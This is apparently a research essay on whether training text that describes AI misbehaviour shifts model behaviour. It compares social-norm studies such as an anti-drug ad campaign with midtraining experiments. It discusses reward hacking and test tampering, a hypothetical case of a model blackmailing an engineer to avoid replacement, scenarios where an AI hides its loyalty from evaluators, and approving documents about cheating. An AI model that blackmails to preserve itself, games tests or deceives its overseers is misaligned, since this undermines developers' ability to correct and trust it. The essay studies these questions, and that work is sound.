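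Health campaigns usually tell people that a good behaviour is common, so these results do not directly test warnings that a bad one is. But both kinds of message depend on people learning what others do and then copying it, and the review gives little reason to think that this happens reliably. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that few studies checked whether a message had changed beliefs about the norm, so it is less clear where the process fails. In Kazakhstan, the researchers had expected rural parents to respond most to claims about their neighbours, but found the opposite. One explanation they offer is that people in small communities can check such a claim against what they see and dismiss it if it doesn't fit.

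The reviews also disagree on whether it helps to add approval or disapproval to a norm message. Papakonstantinou and colleagues found no significant differences between types of norm message. Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff found in *Unpacking Dynamic Norms* that messages saying an environmental behaviour is becoming more or less common worked better when they also appealed to approval. A review of boomerang effects would be more useful here. Kuang, Delea and colleagues plan one in *Protocol for a systematic review of the boomerang effect*, but they define the effect as people who already behave well slipping back after a message about how common good behaviour is. That definition fits the low users in San Marcos, but not a warning that everybody steals the wood. None of the studies above shows that such a warning causes more theft than saying nothing.

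### How training text conveys what is common

A descriptive norm affects people only if they notice what others do, take it as a guide to sensible conduct and act on it. A language model could skip the middle step. It can come to expect deception from AI systems, and act on that expectation, without treating deception as sensible. The step from expecting to acting is the weak point, because the models that Berglund and colleagues trained took it only some of the time.

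Text can convey that a behaviour is common by saying so or by repeating examples of it. A sentence such as "most advanced models deceive their testers" resembles the sign about past visitors, while a thousand stories about deceptive models are more like the litter on the floor. The two can conflict. Suppose a safety report states that a model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced in 2 of 100 test runs, then describes one of the two in detail. A careful human reader learns that blackmail was rare. A model trained on the report gets one sentence with the low figure and several hundred tokens describing blackmail, but no description of the 98 uneventful runs. After a thousand such reports, the corpus contains a thousand detailed accounts of blackmail and hardly any of an AI that accepts being replaced. It is an open question whether the stated rate or the number of examples has more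 influence on a model's behaviour.

Stating how common a behaviour is can also reduce it. Households with above-average electricity use used less after learning what the average was, although regression to the mean may explain the drop. If a model has learned from fiction that an AI facing replacement nearly always resists, an accurate figure of, say, 2% should lower its estimate. A stated rate should do harm only when it is higher than the model's existing estimate.

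The role of attention carries over in part. In focus theory, a person knows both norms, and the situation determines which one guides their behaviour. The prompt plays a similar part for a trained model, as in the toy corpus. But the watermelon rind, a single piece of litter that reduced littering by drawing attention to an otherwise clean floor, has no obvious counterpart. Adding one story of misconduct to a corpus about well-behaved AI should, if anything, slightly raise the probability the model assigns to misconduct, unless the story describes the case as unusual.

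The effect may also be stronger in models than in people. The rural parents in Kazakhstan could observe the people around them, but a model in pretraining can observe AI systems only through its training text. And if the conservative households ignored the norm because it belonged to other people, a model would need a similar reason to disregard a claim about "AI systems". Post-training may provide one by giving the assistant its own character, but a claim about AI systems would still include that character.

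### What models have learned about norms

Experiments on existing models test whether they distinguish what people do from what people approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version. They gave the models records of people bargaining, haggling over prices, deciding whether to trust a seller and playing repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and measured how much probability each model assigned to the possible next moves. Across 10,050 human decisions, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The gap remained when the prompt asked the models to predict what a human would do.

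The post-trained models were better at predicting people's choices in single-round games, between lotteries and in the opening round of longer games. In the single-round games, their predictions were closer to game-theoretic play, which in those games is also fairly close to what people do. They did worse once players could respond to earlier favours and betrayals. Shapira and colleagues conclude that pretraining captures how people behave and that post-training shifts a model towards behaviour people endorse. If the same is true of what models expect from AI systems, post-training should weaken the effect of claims that misbehaviour is common, which would fit the improvement Tice and colleagues saw after post-training. But the experiment tested predictions about humans, and correct play in a game is not the same as conduct that people morally approve of.

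Post-trained models still know a good deal about both kinds of norm. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared the errors of models and individual people on the same scenarios, and the models did better. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked a harder question, about how bystanders respond when somebody breaks a norm. They collected judgements from 871 people on 450 everyday violations and put the same questions to six models. For bystanders who knew the violator, the models were better at predicting what the bystanders would do than what people thought they should do. (The paper gives inconsistent averages, so the size of the gap is uncertain.)

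The models also expected too much punishment. People thought a stranger who saw a violation would do nothing 60% of the time, while the models tended to predict gossip or confrontation. Rai and colleagues suggest that training text may contain more outrage than everyday life does, because restraint gives people little to write about. If so, models learn condemnation partly as a fact about how people react, and overestimate it for the same reason they might overestimate AI misbehaviour. However, all six models had been through post-training, which could also have made them harsher.

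Models also respond to social pressure within a prompt. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told each of six models that it preferred one fruit for decorating a room, that other members of its group preferred another, and that it was time to vote. Four models followed the others more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret, and five did so more often when the vote would count in a performance review. Five also followed the others more often when they had seen the room and knew its colours. This resembles how people conform, both from fear of disapproval and from trust in what others know. Each condition was repeated 120 times, but three of the models ran at a setting that makes them give nearly the same answer every time, so the results are less solid than that number suggests.

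All these experiments test how models respond to a prompt or what they predict about people, so they do not show what happens when the training text includes a claim about how common a behaviour is. *Follow the Norm* (2026) involves training, but it compares models trained to follow norms with models trained to break them. The norm-breaking models gave more self-protective justifications, such as "protect reputation", while the norm-following models referred more to responsibility and boundaries. To isolate the effect of commonness, researchers would have to train copies of one model on documents that describe the same misdeed and condemn it in the same words, but differ in the stated number of AI systems that commit it.

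## The United States anti-drug advertising campaign

The United States government ran the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign to keep young people away from drugs, above all marijuana. The campaign cost nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004, according to *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009). The official evaluation found no good evidence that it reduced young people's drug use and some evidence that it did slight harm, possibly because seeing so many anti-drug advertisements led teenagers to think drug use was common.

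Unlike the sign about past thieves at Petrified Forest, the advertisements openly opposed drug use and at most implied that it was common. In both respects they are closer than the sign to a typical article about AI misbehaviour.

### The advertisements

The government's drug policy office ran the campaign on television and radio, in magazines, cinemas and classrooms, and on basketball backboards. It planned for the average young person to see or hear 2.5 advertisements a week, each 15 to 30 seconds long, for a weekly total of about a minute.

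Some advertisements taught teenagers how to refuse drugs. Others promoted a drug-free life, with a slogan that called a favourite activity, such as soccer, "My Anti-Drug". The rest showed the harm drugs do, from poor school results to the financing of terrorism. According to *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (Orwin, Cadell and colleagues, 2006), these negative messages made up more than half of young people's exposure to the campaign on television and radio. In October 2002, partly because early results had been disappointing, the office switched its youth advertising entirely to the harms of marijuana. It also raised its main target age range from 11–14 to 14–16.

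### How the researchers looked for an effect

The advertisements ran nationwide, so there was no control group. The researchers instead surveyed a national sample of young people at home in four rounds between late 1999 and June 2004, and compared those who remembered many advertisements with those who remembered few. They interviewed 8,117 people aged 9 to 18 in the first round and 5,126 in the last, by which time many had grown too old for the survey. Respondents heard the sensitive questions through headphones and answered on a touch screen, so that nobody else in the room would know their answers.

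The survey measured exposure in two ways. For general exposure, respondents reported how often they had recently come across anti-drug advertising of any kind. For specific exposure, they were played current campaign advertisements on a laptop and reported how often they had seen or heard each one. From the fourth of the survey's nine waves of interviews, some respondents also saw a decoy advertisement that had never been broadcast, which helped the researchers judge how reliable these memories were.

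The most informative analyses tested whether exposure to the ads in one survey round predicted attitudes toward marijuana, or first use of it, in the next round among young people who had never used it. An attitude in 2002 cannot have caused a memory of the ads reported in 2001, so the delay rules out the simplest form of reverse causation.

### Mostly nothing, and a little harm

Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*, report that most analyses showed no effect. The exceptions were unfavourable:

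| Outcome in the following round | γ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to avoid marijuana | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.01 |
| Anti-drug social norms | −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.02 |
| First use of marijuana (round 3 to round 4 only) | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.22 |

The statistic γ (gamma) runs from −1 to +1. To calculate it, one takes all pairs of people who differ in both exposure and outcome, and counts the pairs in which the more exposed person has the higher outcome (C) and those in which that person has the lower one (D). Then

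γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A γ of −0.07 means that the more exposed person had the weaker intention to avoid marijuana in 53.5% of such pairs and the stronger intention in 46.5%. These effects are small, and the interval for first use reaches zero, so that result is of borderline statistical significance.

Of those who had come across fewer than four advertisements a month, 82.3% said in the next round that they would definitely not use marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who had come across 12 or more. The figure for those who had come across 4 to 11 was 78.2%, but it should fall between the other two if each further advertisement did a little more harm. The difference also came almost entirely from the first pair of rounds, where γ was −0.16, compared with 0.01 in the next pair.

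### From advertisements to "other kids use it"

The researchers had not expected any harm, and looked for an explanation after finding signs of it. In the explanation they tested most fully, the advertisements suggest to young people that drug use is widespread, since nobody would pay to fight a rare problem. Those who believe this come to see marijuana as more acceptable, and some then try it. In the terms of focus theory, the advertisements condemned drug use but unintentionally also conveyed a descriptive norm, that drug use is common.

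Orwin and colleagues looked for evidence of each step in the survey data. Young people who recalled more campaign advertisements were less likely to think that only a few of their peers used marijuana regularly, both at the time (γ = −0.07) and in the following round (γ = −0.08). Among those who thought that at least some of their peers used it regularly, 21% had started using it a year later, compared with 9% of the others.

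These figures allow a rough estimate of how much harm the advertisements could have done in this way. Among young people who recalled seeing less than one campaign advertisement a month, 62.7% said in the next round that few of their peers used marijuana. Among those who recalled 12 or more, 53.5% did. If the advertisements caused the whole difference, they moved about 9 in every 100 young people from a group in which 9% start using marijuana to one in which 21% do. That would raise first use by about 1.1 percentage points. This estimate is probably too high, because teenagers whose friends smoke marijuana have good reason to think it common and can also get it more easily. The observed difference in first use between the two exposure groups was 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

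The middle step is weaker than it looks because the survey's index of social norms always included the question about other young people's marijuana use, alongside questions about what parents and friends would expect. When the index and that question move together, part of the agreement comes from counting the same answers twice.

The timing doesn't fit neatly either. Orwin and colleagues suggest that advertisements about harm convey the unintended message most strongly, which would explain why the worst results followed the switch to such advertisements. The table shows their delayed results for specific exposure, grouped by when they measured that exposure. Unfavourable values are negative in the third and fourth columns and positive in the last. Asterisks mark statistical significance.

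| Exposure measured | Share of advertising about harm | Belief that few peers use marijuana (γ) | Anti-drug norms (γ) | First use (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1999 – June 2001 | 0–31% | −0.10* | −0.06* | 0.02 |
| July 2001 – June 2002 | 60–63% | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| July – Dec 2002 | 99% | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Jan – June 2003 | 100% | −0.15* | −0.12* | 0.19* |

The last row fits the suggestion well, but the first two rows go against it, because the unfavourable results were clearer when advertisements about harm were a minority than when they made up more than 60% of the total. The estimates are imprecise enough that this could be due to chance, but so could the strong result in the last row.

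Researchers even disagree about what the advertisements said. The campaign planned to tell teenagers that most of their peers do not use drugs, but Orwin and colleagues found that very few of the advertisements broadcast before mid-2003 did so. Scheier and Grenard (2010), in *Influence of a Nationwide Social Marketing Campaign on Adolescent Drug Use*, describe this message as one of the campaign's main themes. If they are right, young people would have had to conclude the opposite of what many advertisements stated.

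Researchers could better test this explanation by holding beliefs about peers constant and checking whether exposure still predicts a weaker intention to avoid marijuana. If those beliefs explain the effect, the association should shrink. A project at the University of Pennsylvania, where Hornik and Jacobsohn worked on the evaluation, proposed this test, according to its entry on Grantome, a database of research grants. It also proposed to examine other possibilities, including whether the advertisements had strengthened beliefs in the pleasures of marijuana and whether their effect depended on viewers finding them exaggerated. The grant ran until August 2007. More than a year later, Hornik and Jacobsohn still described the belief that drug use is common as only "one possible mechanism".

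The explanation matters for AI because text can suggest that a behaviour is common without saying so. A guide to catching deceptive models, for example, suggests by its existence that enough models deceive to make it worth writing. Even without inferring why the guide was written, a language model in pretraining learns that deception often comes up in text about AI. Whether it also learns to expect deception is less certain. A model trained on fire-safety leaflets, which mention fire on every page, can still continue a story about an office without adding a fire, because it has also trained on many stories about offices where nothing catches fire. Text about AI systems simply doing what they were asked is probably much scarcer.

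### How strong is the case for harm?

The evaluation's findings depend on what young people remembered. Between 2000 and 2004, the share who recalled seeing campaign advertisements on television at least once a week doubled from 37% to 74%, while the weekly volume of youth advertising rose by less than a fifth. Later advertisements may have been more memorable or stayed on the air longer, but recall evidently reflected more than exposure. A teenager who is curious about marijuana may well pay more attention to advertisements about it, and may also be more likely to try it the next year. This would produce a delayed association between recall and marijuana use even if the advertisements had no effect.

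The researchers tried to remove such differences statistically by adjusting for close friends' marijuana use, sensation-seeking, school performance, family life and many other factors. The delayed analyses also adjusted for earlier attitudes, but no set of adjustments can cover every difference. Scheier and Grenard have the opposite concern, that adjusting for factors such as friends' drug use may remove part of the process the researchers wanted to study.

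More than 94% of respondents reported seeing or hearing at least one anti-drug message a month, so the study compared more advertising with less rather than with none. In the delayed analyses, the young people with the least specific exposure differed from the other groups, which hardly differed from one another. One advertisement a month may be enough to cause the damage, but it seems at least as likely that teenagers who recall almost no advertisements are unusual in other ways. After the switch to advertisements about harm, very few of the least exposed group began using marijuana. Orwin and colleagues could not explain this, and it contributed to their most worrying result.

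The number of comparisons also weakens the evidence but does not invalidate it. Excluding pooled figures, Orwin and colleagues report 48 delayed associations, seven of them statistically significant. Chance alone would produce two or three significant associations, about half of them favouring the campaign, but all seven were unfavourable. This one-sided pattern is harder to dismiss than any single result. However, the outcomes overlap, and if teenagers who are curious about drugs remember more advertisements, that would bias all the associations against the campaign.

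Scheier and Grenard instead analysed the same survey by tracking how each person's awareness of the campaign and drug use, including alcohol and cigarettes, changed with age. Between the ages of 12 and 14, all the significant links between rising awareness and drug use were unfavourable. Among older teenagers, binge drinking and smoking fell as awareness rose, but for this result they measured awareness by hours of television watched, which is weak evidence that anyone noticed an anti-drug advertisement. In a further set of models, 15 effects were unfavourable and five favourable, and none of the favourable ones involved marijuana. Their results are more mixed than the official ones but still give little evidence that the campaign worked. They add that resentment at being told what to do could explain the harm just as well as beliefs about peers could, and that both explanations still needed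 testing.

*ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, judged the evaluation sound. The researchers could not assign exposure at random and had no data from before the campaign, but the GAO thought they had dealt adequately with both problems. It advised Congress to consider limiting the campaign's funding until the drug policy office could show that some version of the campaign worked. The drug policy office disagreed, saying the findings did not reflect the campaign's effectiveness. The audit's firmest conclusion was that the campaign had not reduced young people's drug use. It described the unfavourable effects on first use as small and confined to some periods and subgroups, which seems about right.

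The office later rebranded the campaign as "Above the Influence", with advertisements that presented marijuana as an obstacle to independence and ambition. Slater and colleagues (2011), in a passage quoted by Drug Policy Facts, found that young people with more exposure to it were less likely to take up marijuana, and found no sign of the harm the earlier campaign may have caused. They acknowledge that their evidence also rested on self-reports and associations. If the earlier campaign looked harmful only because curious teenagers remember more anti-drug advertising, the later one should have looked harmful too. Either that bias is weaker than it seems, or something else about the second study hid it. If the bias is weak, the content of the advertisements probably mattered, and a campaign can condemn a behaviour for years without making it more attractive.

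### Videos of young smokers with a warning

An experiment on smoking avoids several of these problems. In *Counteracting the Influence of Peer Smoking on YouTube*, Romer and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 999 people aged 15 to 19 to watch one of two short videos online. One showed a mosaic of YouTube clips of adolescents smoking, followed by a message about the risk of death those smokers faced. The other was about cooking salmon (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Counteracting the influence of adolescent peer smoking on YouTube*, 2017).

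The smoking video made some viewers think that smoking was more common (the descriptive norm). However, after watching it, viewers also had stronger beliefs about the dangers of smoking and a less favourable attitude to it, and they considered it less socially acceptable (the injunctive norm).

This experiment is the closest human parallel to a document that describes AI misbehaviour and then condemns it. The clips correspond to the description and the health message to the condemnation, and the control group saw neither. The experiment shows that condemnation can influence how people judge a behaviour even while the accompanying examples raise their estimate of how common it is. It cannot show how much the warning contributed, because no group watched the clips without it. The reported results concern beliefs and attitudes, so they do not establish whether viewers later smoked more or less.

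The result is fairly reassuring for teenagers, because someone who thinks smoking is common but foolish has a reason not to smoke. It would be less reassuring for a language model, which may act the way it expects AI systems to act even if it has learned that people disapprove of that behavior.

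## Experiments that changed how AI is portrayed in training documents

Between January 2025 and September 2026, four groups directly tested whether language models behave like the AI systems in their training documents. They trained models on documents in which AI systems behave badly or well, then measured the models' behaviour. Such documents can shift a model towards the behaviour they describe, most clearly on tests that resemble the documents. In more realistic tests the effect was small or absent, and a small amount of later training could override it.

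These experiments changed what the AI in the documents does. None of them kept a misdeed the same and changed only how it was judged, so they don't show whether condemning a misdeed makes a document safer to train on. Two further studies from 2026 come closer to answering that question because they added judgements to training text.

### Documents about whether Claude cheats

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by tampering with a test so that faulty code passes. In January 2025, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic had a Claude model write two sets of documents about it, one in which Claude hacks rewards whenever it can and one in which it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking in general terms without demonstrating it, and they use related vocabulary about equally often, so a difference between models trained on them should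 not come from one set mentioning the subject more.

The researchers trained several base models on one set or the other and gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. In one task, they asked the model for a list of likely donors to a political campaign and told it that only the number of donors and their wealth would count. The model could do well by padding the list with rich people who had no interest in giving. They also told the model that nobody would monitor the scratchpad where it reasoned before answering. The table gives the results for the largest model and for Haiku, a smaller Claude model.

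| Model | Measure | No extra documents | Claude always hacks | Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Hacks rewards | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest | Reasons about getting reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | Hacks rewards | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku | Reasons about getting reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Both models cheated more after training on documents in which Claude cheats, and less after training on documents in which it doesn't. Two other models in the series were partial exceptions. The documents about a cheating Claude did not increase cheating in model L, and the researchers don't know why. The documents about an honest Claude did not reduce cheating in model S, which drifted off task in 10–15% of its answers anyway. The measure is also imprecise, because one criterion for cheating was whether a description of a painting used pretentious language, which an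 honest model might also do.

The documents about an honest Claude reduced cheating in the largest model but also made it reason about reward roughly four times as often. Hu and colleagues trace the increase to documents claiming that the best way to get reward is to do what the user wants. The model apparently learned a questionable motive along with the good behaviour. The same documents barely changed how often Haiku reasoned about reward.

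After a minimal round of further training that rewarded only correct formatting, the Haiku model trained on documents about a cheating Claude tried to overwrite the tests for its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without extra documents, and it also deceived more. Realistic post-training, whether by example or by reinforcement, reduced the tampering to about zero and removed almost all of the extra deception. However, after one form of reinforcement learning, deceptive reasoning was still at 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

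Milder effects were more persistent. Models that had read about a cheating Claude still cheated slightly more after every kind of post-training, though some of these differences may be due to chance. The benefit of reading about an honest Claude remained after reinforcement learning but not after training by example. The researchers applied each method separately and expect that combining several in sequence, as is normal, would remove more of these effects.

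In another experiment, the researchers first used training by example to make reasoning about reward rare in all the models, then trained them in an environment that rewarded cheating. All the models learned to cheat more, but those previously trained on documents about a cheating Claude also reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The documents evidently had a lasting effect that ordinary tests did not detect but that rewarding cheating could reveal.

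These experiments used far more concentrated text than a model is normally trained on. The researchers trained on 92 to 150 million tokens about one habit of one model, three times over, at the end of pretraining. On the web, such claims are scattered among text on other subjects.

### Four versions of the web

Tice and colleagues came closer to normal conditions by mixing their documents into pretraining from the start. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They removed discussion of AI from one version of the web text using a list of terms that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. To two other versions they added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One set showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other showed them behaving well.

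They then tested the models on 4,174 questions, each offering an AI system a choice between two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor. It can make the new system share its developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while hiding this from the evaluators. The synthetic documents described AIs in the same situations as 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents per question in each direction. The remaining questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents. These are the rates at which the base models chose the misaligned action:

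| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, which supports the suspicion that ordinary text about AI does some harm. Adding more text about misaligned AI made the model worse only on situations it had read about. Adding text about aligned AI helped much more, and almost as much on the textbook questions as on the others.

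The difference between the last two rows is too large to be a matter of numbers alone. Suppose a model simply weighs the misaligned AIs it has read about against the aligned ones. A rate of 45% then corresponds to odds of 0.82 to 1. For the rate to reach 51%, the odds must rise to 1.04, so the added documents must weigh about 0.22 on the same scale. Putting that weight on the aligned side instead gives

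odds = 0.82 / (1 + 0.22) ≈ 0.67

or a misalignment rate of about 40%. The actual rate was 9%, so the aligned documents must have had some other advantage. One possibility is that the AI in them often considers the harmful action and rejects it, which gives the model a reason as well as an example. Another is that they teach a simpler lesson. A model can apply the rule "an AI picks whichever option sounds responsible" to almost any question in the test.

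The higher rates are hard to interpret because guessing gives 50%. Tice and colleagues presented every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%. A rate of 51% could mean that the model predicts AI systems will misbehave about half the time, or that it makes no consistent prediction. The low rates in the last row are better evidence that the models learned something from the documents.

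All three models had the same post-training and a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI fell between the two. Tice and colleagues suggest that this reversal occurred because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. The reversal did not occur on every training schedule, however. Some models given the documents about misaligned AI only towards the end of base training were still more misaligned after post-training.

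In a variation, the researchers added AI characters to old novels, including a cheerful, loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories showed AI in a good light and came to about 880 million tokens, but they helped far less than the documents about specific high-stakes decisions. Too much of the text may have been plot and scenery, or a loyal companion on a raft may have too little in common with an AI that could deceive its developers.

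### A larger model and more realistic tests

Models of this size cannot handle realistic tests in which an AI uses tools or works through a long task. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI and another on the same number about aligned AI. A third copy received neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, without any safety training that might have hidden the documents' effect.

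The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but their results were much closer together than in the original study. The results were closer still on the textbook questions. The models no longer ranked in the expected order on questions less closely related to the documents.

Seven tests used chat prompts on topics such as deception, sabotage of oversight and blackmail to avoid being replaced. The two models trained on text about AI scored about the same on five of them. The model trained on text about aligned AI did better on the blackmail test, but the one trained on text about misaligned AI did better on difficult dilemmas about human well-being. The average scores of all three models did not differ significantly when they were tested as agents, in tests that included chances to break rules secretly and coding problems that could be passed only by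 cheating.

Most surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI did at least as well on all seven chat tests as the third model, which had no extra documents, and substantially better on blackmail. A boomerang effect would have made it do worse. OpenAI tentatively suggests that any documents about alignment, good or bad, make the subject more salient to a model, which then learns good behaviour more readily from later training.

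The experiment lacked a control needed to support that explanation. The third model got no additional text, so the other two might also have improved after training on 230,000 documents about something else. The researchers also warn that documents about AI may teach a model to recognise alignment tests, in which case it could score better without being any safer in use.

It is unclear why the documents mattered so much more in the earlier study. The amount of text probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from about 500 million tokens added late, compared with OpenAI's 340 million. But OpenAI's model was more capable, had gone through reinforcement learning, and reasoned before answering. Any of these differences could weaken the link between what a model expects an AI to do and what it does itself.

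### When later examples disagree with the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much contrary training it takes to undo the effect of such documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. Some clerks follow a charter that never mentions cost and gives priority to the qualified crews that have had the least work, while others pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about one kind of clerk or the other.

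They then trained the models on 8,192 examples of assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples taught the task without showing which motive was behind the answer. On new cases where the two motives conflicted, each model usually followed the motive described in its earlier training documents. The model trained on documents about charter-following clerks followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about cost-cutting clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

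The researchers next replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the cost-cutting model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time.

Only the 2% of examples that contradicted the documents gave the model a reason to prefer one motive, because the other 98% fitted both equally well. This may explain how so few examples had an effect. Both motives also weakened when 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured low cost, which is harder to explain in this way and suggests that the documents' influence was fragile.

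The change did not show in conversation, where the charter model discussed and endorsed the charter about as often after the contrary examples as without them. In a separate reinforcement learning test, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning, used it to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheap one.

Another experiment tested whether models would follow rules they had read about but never seen applied. The later training examples covered five of the charter's seven rules. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in one about a quarter of its size. In a second invented setting, a programming language with odd rules, compliance with the rules missing from the examples fell as the later training went on.

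The documents contained many worked examples of clerks applying the charter. For the two untaught rules, Baines and colleagues replaced these with equally long general descriptions of models that comply, and the gain in compliance shrank in both models. Here, the models learned more per token from repeated examples of a behaviour than from statements that it is common. If the same holds for misconduct, a step-by-step account of one AI deceiving its testers may do more harm than an equally long discussion of how often AI systems deceive. General statements can also do harm, since the documents about a cheating Claude contained no demonstrations and still increased cheating.

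Most conditions in this study had a single training run. Real text about AI may also have a stronger effect than the study's documents about an invented world. A model has read about these clerks only in the researchers' documents, but the expectation that AI systems scheme comes from decades of fiction and commentary, and a few hundred examples might not displace it so easily.

### A claim about behaviour is not a judgement

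In the first experiment, the statement behind the reassuring documents was that Claude "will NEVER reward hack", which is a descriptive norm, like the Petrified Forest sign about the honest majority. A condemnation would have said that reward hacking is wrong, which could be true even if Claude did it regularly. Hu and colleagues list the statements they used to generate both sets of documents, and none of them judges reward hacking, so the experiment did not compare approval of cheating with disapproval.

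The two sets of documents differ in more than Claude's conduct. In the documents about a cheating Claude, Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit and cheating is the most efficient way to get reward. In the others, the environments are secure and honest work earns the most reward. A model could therefore have cheated more because it learned that Claude cheats or that cheating works. The other experiments also changed more than the AI's conduct.

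| Experiment | How the AI's conduct differs | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Always or never hacks rewards | Whether hacking is possible and whether it pays |
| Tice and colleagues; OpenAI | Chooses the harmful or the safe action | The AI's reasons for rejecting the other action |
| Baines and colleagues | Follows a charter or cuts costs | Whether the AI has a set of rules to obey |

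In the documents that Tice and colleagues wrote and OpenAI reused, the AI's judgement changes along with its conduct. An AI that reports a security flaw explains why staying silent would be wrong, and one that stays silent also has reasons. The narrator may express a view too. OpenAI prints the openings of two such documents. In one, a film summary, a monitoring system chooses transparency, and the narrator remarks that safety depends on honesty. In the other, a news feature, a monitor keeps quiet about a flaw, and the writer asks what this means for the design of safer systems. Neither narrator seems to favour silence. If that is typical, the two sets of documents differ a good deal in how the AI behaves but little in what people think of its behaviour.

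If most of the documents about misaligned AI treated the misconduct as a problem, the rise from 45% to 51% shows that disapproval did not fully protect the model. If most were neutral, we can't conclude anything from the rise about the effect of disapproval.

### Documents that approve of cheating

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (September 2026) deliberately shifted the judgement of reward hacking towards approval. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents in which reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and repair weaknesses. One document describes an AI that drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing a race, then explains how the search for such loopholes became a foundation of trustworthy AI.

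The researchers hoped these documents would prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. A model that cheats on coding tests, for instance, may become more willing to deceive or blackmail people. If the model believed cheating was acceptable, learning to cheat might not change the rest of its character.

They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on the documents and then rewarded it for passing coding tests that contained mistakes, so cheating was the way to succeed. Before the coding stage, the documents seemed to have worked. The model spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even when someone argued against it, and judged examples of its own cheating more leniently.

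The model trained on the documents then became more misaligned than one trained without them. On a 0-to-1 average of ten measures, including blackmail and framing a colleague, four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The same idea did prevent the wider misalignment when a prompt during the second stage called the cheating acceptable.

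Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between reward hacking and misalignment, which they were written to break. They also tested documents linking reward hacking to moral reasoning that judges acts by their consequences. The model had no strong prior association between the two, and it reasoned more in that style after learning to cheat. Documents may create a link more easily than they remove one.

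Condemning reward hacking would reinforce its existing association with untrustworthy AI. A document that calls reward hacking the mark of an untrustworthy AI might discourage a model from starting to cheat. But if later training rewards the model for cheating anyway, the same document could make it more likely to take on the rest of an untrustworthy AI's character. This is a guess, because the study had no condemning documents. It also had no neutral ones, and the approving documents included facts about particular hacks as well as praise. The model trained on them learned to cheat sooner, so we cannot attribute the extra misalignment to approval alone.

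### The same text with and without a verdict

Of these studies, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to changing only the judgement. The researchers inserted a short comment at a random point in each of about 51 million ordinary web documents, a tenth of the total. Half of the text in these documents was harmful and half was harmless. The comments average 53 tokens and judge the preceding text against a written set of values. They are in the first person and follow a marker that identifies the assistant as the speaker. The researchers trained a control model on the same documents without the comments.

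A model with 3 billion parameters, pretrained on web pages with comments that judged them, was tested on dilemmas that offer an AI a risky or deceptive option. It chose that option about 18 percentage points less often than the control model. The comments were about web pages, but the model applied the values behind them to its own conduct. Removing the harmful documents did not produce this improvement, and neither did adding the comments only at the end of pretraining.

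This is good evidence that an assistant can come to resemble the writer who judges rather than the people the text describes. But the speaker in these comments was explicitly the assistant, an advantage that a newspaper's condemnation of a rogue AI lacks. In a smaller model, Minder and colleagues also tested third-person versions of the comments and, separately, plain summaries in their place. On questions about following the written values, both left the model close to the control. The third-person comments had about as little effect as the summaries, even though they still judged the text as a journalist or researcher would.

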